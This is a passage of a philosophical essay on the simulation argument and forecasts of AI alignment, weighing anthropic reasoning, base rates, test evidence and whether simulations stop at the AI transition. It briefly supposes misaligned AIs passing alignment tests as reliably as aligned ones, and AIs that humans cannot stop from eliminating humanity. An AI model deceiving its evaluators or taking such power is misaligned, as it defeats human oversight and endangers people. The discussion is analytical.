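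Under SSA, the result depends heavily on which group you compare yourself with. Suppose simulators give experiences only to the 10,000 people who build advanced AI. If you compare yourself with all eight billion people alive, you are 800,000 times as likely to be a builder in a simulation as outside one. That falls to ten times if you compare yourself only with 100,000 people who think seriously about simulations, including the 10,000 builders.

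### Are most people who think they are real right?

One objection to the simulation argument is that running a mind takes about the same resources whether or not the mind knows where it is. A future civilization has no obvious reason to devote far more resources to misled minds than to minds that know where they are. So, averaged over all the places where minds believe they are, most minds are right, perhaps by a thousand to one. You believe that you live in the early 21st century, so you are probably right too.

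An average over all beliefs may not hold for ours. Suppose $10^{12}$ people live before anyone can simulate a civilization, and their descendants later create $10^{18}$ virtual minds. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of those virtual minds wrongly believes it lives in the earlier period. More than 99.9% of all minds are then right about where they are. But $10^{14}$ virtual minds and $10^{12}$ real people believe they live in the earlier period, so 99% of the minds with that belief are wrong. We already know that we seem to live before such simulations exist, so we should use the 99% error rate.

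This answers the argument from averages, but we still need a reason for anyone to create a hundred misled minds for each person who really lived in this period. Someone in the same discussion used Windows 95 as a comparison. If it had been conscious and had known how quickly computers were improving, it might have concluded that it was running on a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. Most copies would have been wrong, because they ran on ordinary PCs and few people emulated Windows 95 later.

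### Would a simulated world look like ours?

Alexander's critic also argues that most simulated worlds would show signs of being simulated. They might have no history, or the simulator might appear openly, like a god. Our world has a coherent past going back to the Big Bang, as a real world would, which is evidence that it is real. Schwarz likewise expects most programs that generate experiences to produce poorer and more chaotic ones than ours.

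The ordinariness of our world is evidence that we are not simulated, but how much it lowers the chance depends on how many simulated minds there are. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated minds for each real person in our position, and one in 10,000 of them sees a world as ordinary as ours. Then there is one simulated mind seeing such a world for every ten real people, so the chance that we are simulated is about 9%. If there are instead a million simulated minds for each real person, 100 of them see such a world, and the chance is about 99%.

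The critic thinks Bostrom's argument therefore has a hidden condition, that civilizations run *mostly* simulations of their ancestors. This seems too strong, because the argument only requires simulated people in ordinary-looking worlds to outnumber real people. In the case with a million simulated minds, 99.99% live in worlds that look artificial, and we would still probably be simulated.

The critic's other main objection, which also came up in our discussion of rival-mapping, is that an AI would have better uses for its resources, such as creating blissful minds. Even with plenty to spare, it might not run simulations, just as most of us wouldn't sort thousands of stones into prime-numbered piles however rich we were. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why even a research project would simulate a whole world rather than a small region for a short time. He thinks such doubts about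 motive do more damage than merely reducing the probability by some factor.

A reader of the critic's post replied that humans would love to simulate the origin of life, even though we are far more complex than the first cells. The reader suggested that an AI might be curious about us in the same way. That seems plausible, but a few simulations could satisfy that curiosity.

Schwarz would give the simulation hypothesis almost no credence even if simulated people were numerous. The hypothesis that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow fits all our observations, but nobody should take it seriously. Schwarz treats the simulation hypothesis the same way because it adds a hidden layer of reality that our ordinary methods can't detect. This view requires rejecting Bostrom's indifference principle. Thomas, by contrast, concludes that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Philosophers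 who have thought carefully about the question therefore give probabilities that span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Weighting the forecast

We can combine the possibilities with a weighted average. Let $s$ be the chance that we are simulated, $B_{sim}$ the base rate of alignment we would estimate if we knew we were simulated, and $B_{real}$ the one we would estimate if we knew we weren't. The overall estimate is

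$$B = s \, B_{sim} + (1 - s) \, B_{real}$$

Suppose the probability $s$ that we are simulated is 20%, roughly the figure Bostrom has defended, and the estimate is 60% if we are simulated and 50% if we are not. Then the overall estimate is $0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 52\%$.

| Chance that we are simulated | Overall estimate of the base rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.1% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 66% | 56.6% |
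| 90% | 59% |

The direction of the change is uncertain too, because being simulated is evidence against alignment if misaligned successors run more simulations than aligned ones. If being simulated lowered the probability of alignment to 40% and $s$ were still 20%, the overall probability would be 48%.

The 52% also requires $B_{real}$ to stay at 50%, and it may not. If being simulated is evidence that alignment usually succeeds, being real can be evidence that it usually fails. In the earlier example with two possible base realities, where aligned successors run ten simulations each and misaligned ones run one, about 11% of people near a transition are real if alignment usually succeeds and about 26% if it rarely does. Under SSA, with those people as the reference class, someone who learned that they were real should lower their confidence that alignment usually succeeds from 50% to about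 29%. Learning that they were simulated would raise it to 55%. Weighted by the probability of each discovery, these two figures average exactly 50%, so considering the possibility of being simulated does not by itself change that confidence.

Under SIA, $B_{real}$ does stay the same in this example, because both base realities contain the same number of real transitions. The overall estimate then rises, because SIA treats the fact that we are near a transition as evidence for the reality with more people near one. So even the two-point change depends on which method we use.

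### From all civilizations to ours

The base rate covers every civilization that builds advanced AI, but we want to forecast only our own. We know a lot about ours that we don't know about the others, such as how its companies train AI and how its AIs behave in tests.

Suppose a test gives a good result 90% of the time if an AI is aligned and 30% of the time if it is misaligned. Starting from a base rate of 50%, a good result raises our confidence in alignment to 75%. If the simulation argument raises the base rate to 52%, the same result brings our confidence to about 76%. The simulation argument therefore changes the forecast by one or two points, compared with 25 for the test.

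With enough direct evidence, the base rate might not matter at all. Suppose alignment succeeds in 90% of careful civilizations and 30% of careless ones. If half of all civilizations are careful, the base rate is 60%, and if only a tenth are, it is 36%. A civilization that knows it is careful should forecast 90% in either case.

The base rate matters more when we can't trust our evidence. If misaligned AIs pass an alignment test as often as aligned ones, a pass gives us no reason to move our forecast from the base rate. We would most like to know how often alignment succeeds in civilizations whose AIs looked like ours, but we can't learn that from the number of simulations. Our estimate of the base rate also comes largely from our own AI. If we see worrying behavior in our AIs, conclude that alignment is probably hard everywhere, and then lower our own forecast for that reason, we have used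 the same evidence twice.

Alexander's own forecast shows how much ordinary evidence can change a forecast. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop from eliminating humanity would want to do it. The estimate is 50% if companies worked on safety only as much as normal commercial incentives encourage, and 20% with the present level of effort. Alexander also thinks that having a really good alignment team with years to work and plenty of computing power, rather than a mediocre team rushed by its company, lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points. These are one person's judgments, but each difference is at least ten times the two points we got from the simulation argument.

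### The simulation might stop first

A forecast of our transition normally assumes that it will have an outcome. If we are simulated, it may not.

Turchin and colleagues expect most simulations to end around the arrival of superhuman AI, mainly because a new superintelligence would probably start running simulations of its own, and continuing for long after that would take an enormous amount of computing power. But a simulator that stops before the AI improves itself misses the most interesting data. A simulator that wants to know how transitions go will therefore tend to stop soon after it has seen what sort of AI appears.

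Some of our computing may already take a lot of computation to simulate. Turchin and colleagues point out that in 2019 the Bitcoin network performed about $10^{23}$ operations per second, which a simulator couldn't easily approximate. Using Bostrom's estimates, the brains of eight billion people perform between about $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ operations per second. So Bitcoin adds roughly an eighth to the computation needed to simulate everybody's brains on the lowest estimate, and almost nothing on the highest. Neither increase is likely to make a simulator give up, but computers that did far more work than all human brains might.

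They also apply a version of the doomsday argument. If you are at a random moment in your simulation, there is an even chance that it will end before it has run for twice as long as it has so far. A simulation that began in 1900 would have an even chance of ending within about the next 126 years. However, this ignores anything we might know about the simulator's purpose, and a simulator that studies AI transitions would choose when to stop by looking at the AI.

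*Our Reality* also predicts that the simulation will stop around the transition. It adds that the simulation might end if we guarantee that we build only a certain type of AI, because the simulator would then know the answer. On this view, solving alignment could end the simulation as easily as failing at it. One commenter added this possibility to an existing list of worries about AI.

Some simulations would continue. Turchin and colleagues expect people in resurrection simulations to move on to an afterlife, and suggest that a simulated AI that proved benevolent might merge with its creator. Alexander imagines a law in base reality that requires simulators to give people in simulations a utopia even if the AI those people built kills them, but he also accepts that the simulators might switch everything off without telling anyone.

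The possibility that we are in a simulation that stops before the outcome can change a forecast much more than the base rate does. Suppose direct evidence gives our transition a 75% chance of ending in alignment if it ends at all. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, and that nine in ten such simulations stop before the outcome.

| What happens to our transition | Probability |
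|---|---|
| It ends in alignment | 61.5% |
| It ends some other way | 20.5% |
| The simulation stops first | 18% |

The chance of alignment falls by 13.5 percentage points, and the chance of every other outcome falls in the same proportion. Alignment therefore still succeeds in 75% of the cases that have an outcome. If we lived to see the outcome, we should become about 98% confident that we were real, because most simulations would have stopped by then.

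### Should it change what we do?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, proposed a similar idea before *Our Reality* did. In the discussion of that post, he says he doesn't take the idea very seriously because it rests on many assumptions and he distrusts anthropic reasoning. He also thinks a simulation is most useful if its physics matches base reality, so he would follow roughly the same policy whether we are simulated, real or both.

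Another commenter reaches the same conclusion by arguing that anyone simulating us would do it because our decisions match decisions that affect huge resources somewhere else. If so, we should act as we would want people with that influence to act. Alexander also thinks we should fight hard for a good outcome, because the simulators may be finding out whether species like ours survive to decide what terms to offer those species in acausal trade.

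A participant on the other side argues that being switched off matters to anyone who cares about their own survival. If real civilizations like ours mostly go extinct anyway, even a small chance of escaping the simulation or negotiating with its owners could be worth more than efforts to help base reality. Others suggest temporarily pausing AI development, since a simulator waiting to see our AI would have to keep the simulation running.

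This disagreement is partly about what we care about and partly about the number of simulations. Suppose a good transition in base reality leads to $10^{20}$ future lives, and some action raises its chance by one in a million. The action is worth $10^{14}$ lives on average. A ten-year pause in a simulation gives eight billion people ten more years each, or a billion 80-year lifetimes in total. If there are 1,000 simulations for each real transition, and the people in all of them make the same choice, the pause gains $10^{12}$ lifetimes, so the action that helps base reality is worth 100 times as much. With more than 100,000 simulations for each real transition, the pause is worth more. Someone who cares only about their own next ten years can ignore the future lives and consider only the chance that they are simulated.

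This calculation favors the pause because it assumes that the simulator will wait. A simulator that stops on a fixed date won't, and one that finds the pause boring might stop sooner. Turchin and colleagues quote Hanson's advice that people who may be simulated should be entertaining and live more for today. That advice would suit a simulator that wants entertainment, but not one that wants to measure something.

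Negotiating with the simulators requires even more assumptions. Alexander's critic accepts that we might be simulated, but objects that pleading or trading works only if the simulators are listening and we can sway them. The critic adds that simulators who cared about our welfare probably wouldn't have put us here.

The risk of being switched off could matter for at least one choice even if we don't know what the simulators want to see. Physicists have proposed experiments to test whether we are simulated, for example by looking for signs in cosmic rays that space is a grid. Greene argues that we should weigh the value of such experiments against the risk of termination. A negative result would leave things as they were, but a positive one could make the simulation useless for research and so lead the simulators to shut it down.

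*Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) replies that real civilizations also wonder at some stage whether they are simulated, so an accurate simulation has to include that stage. Simulators would expect experiments that test for a simulation, and could fix the flaw or make the equipment give the wrong answer. Turchin and colleagues agree that philosophical speculation probably won't end a simulation, but think an undeniable glitch could, unless the simulator rewinds and corrects it. On either view, we can discuss the simulation argument safely, and Greene's warning applies only to experiments that might succeed.
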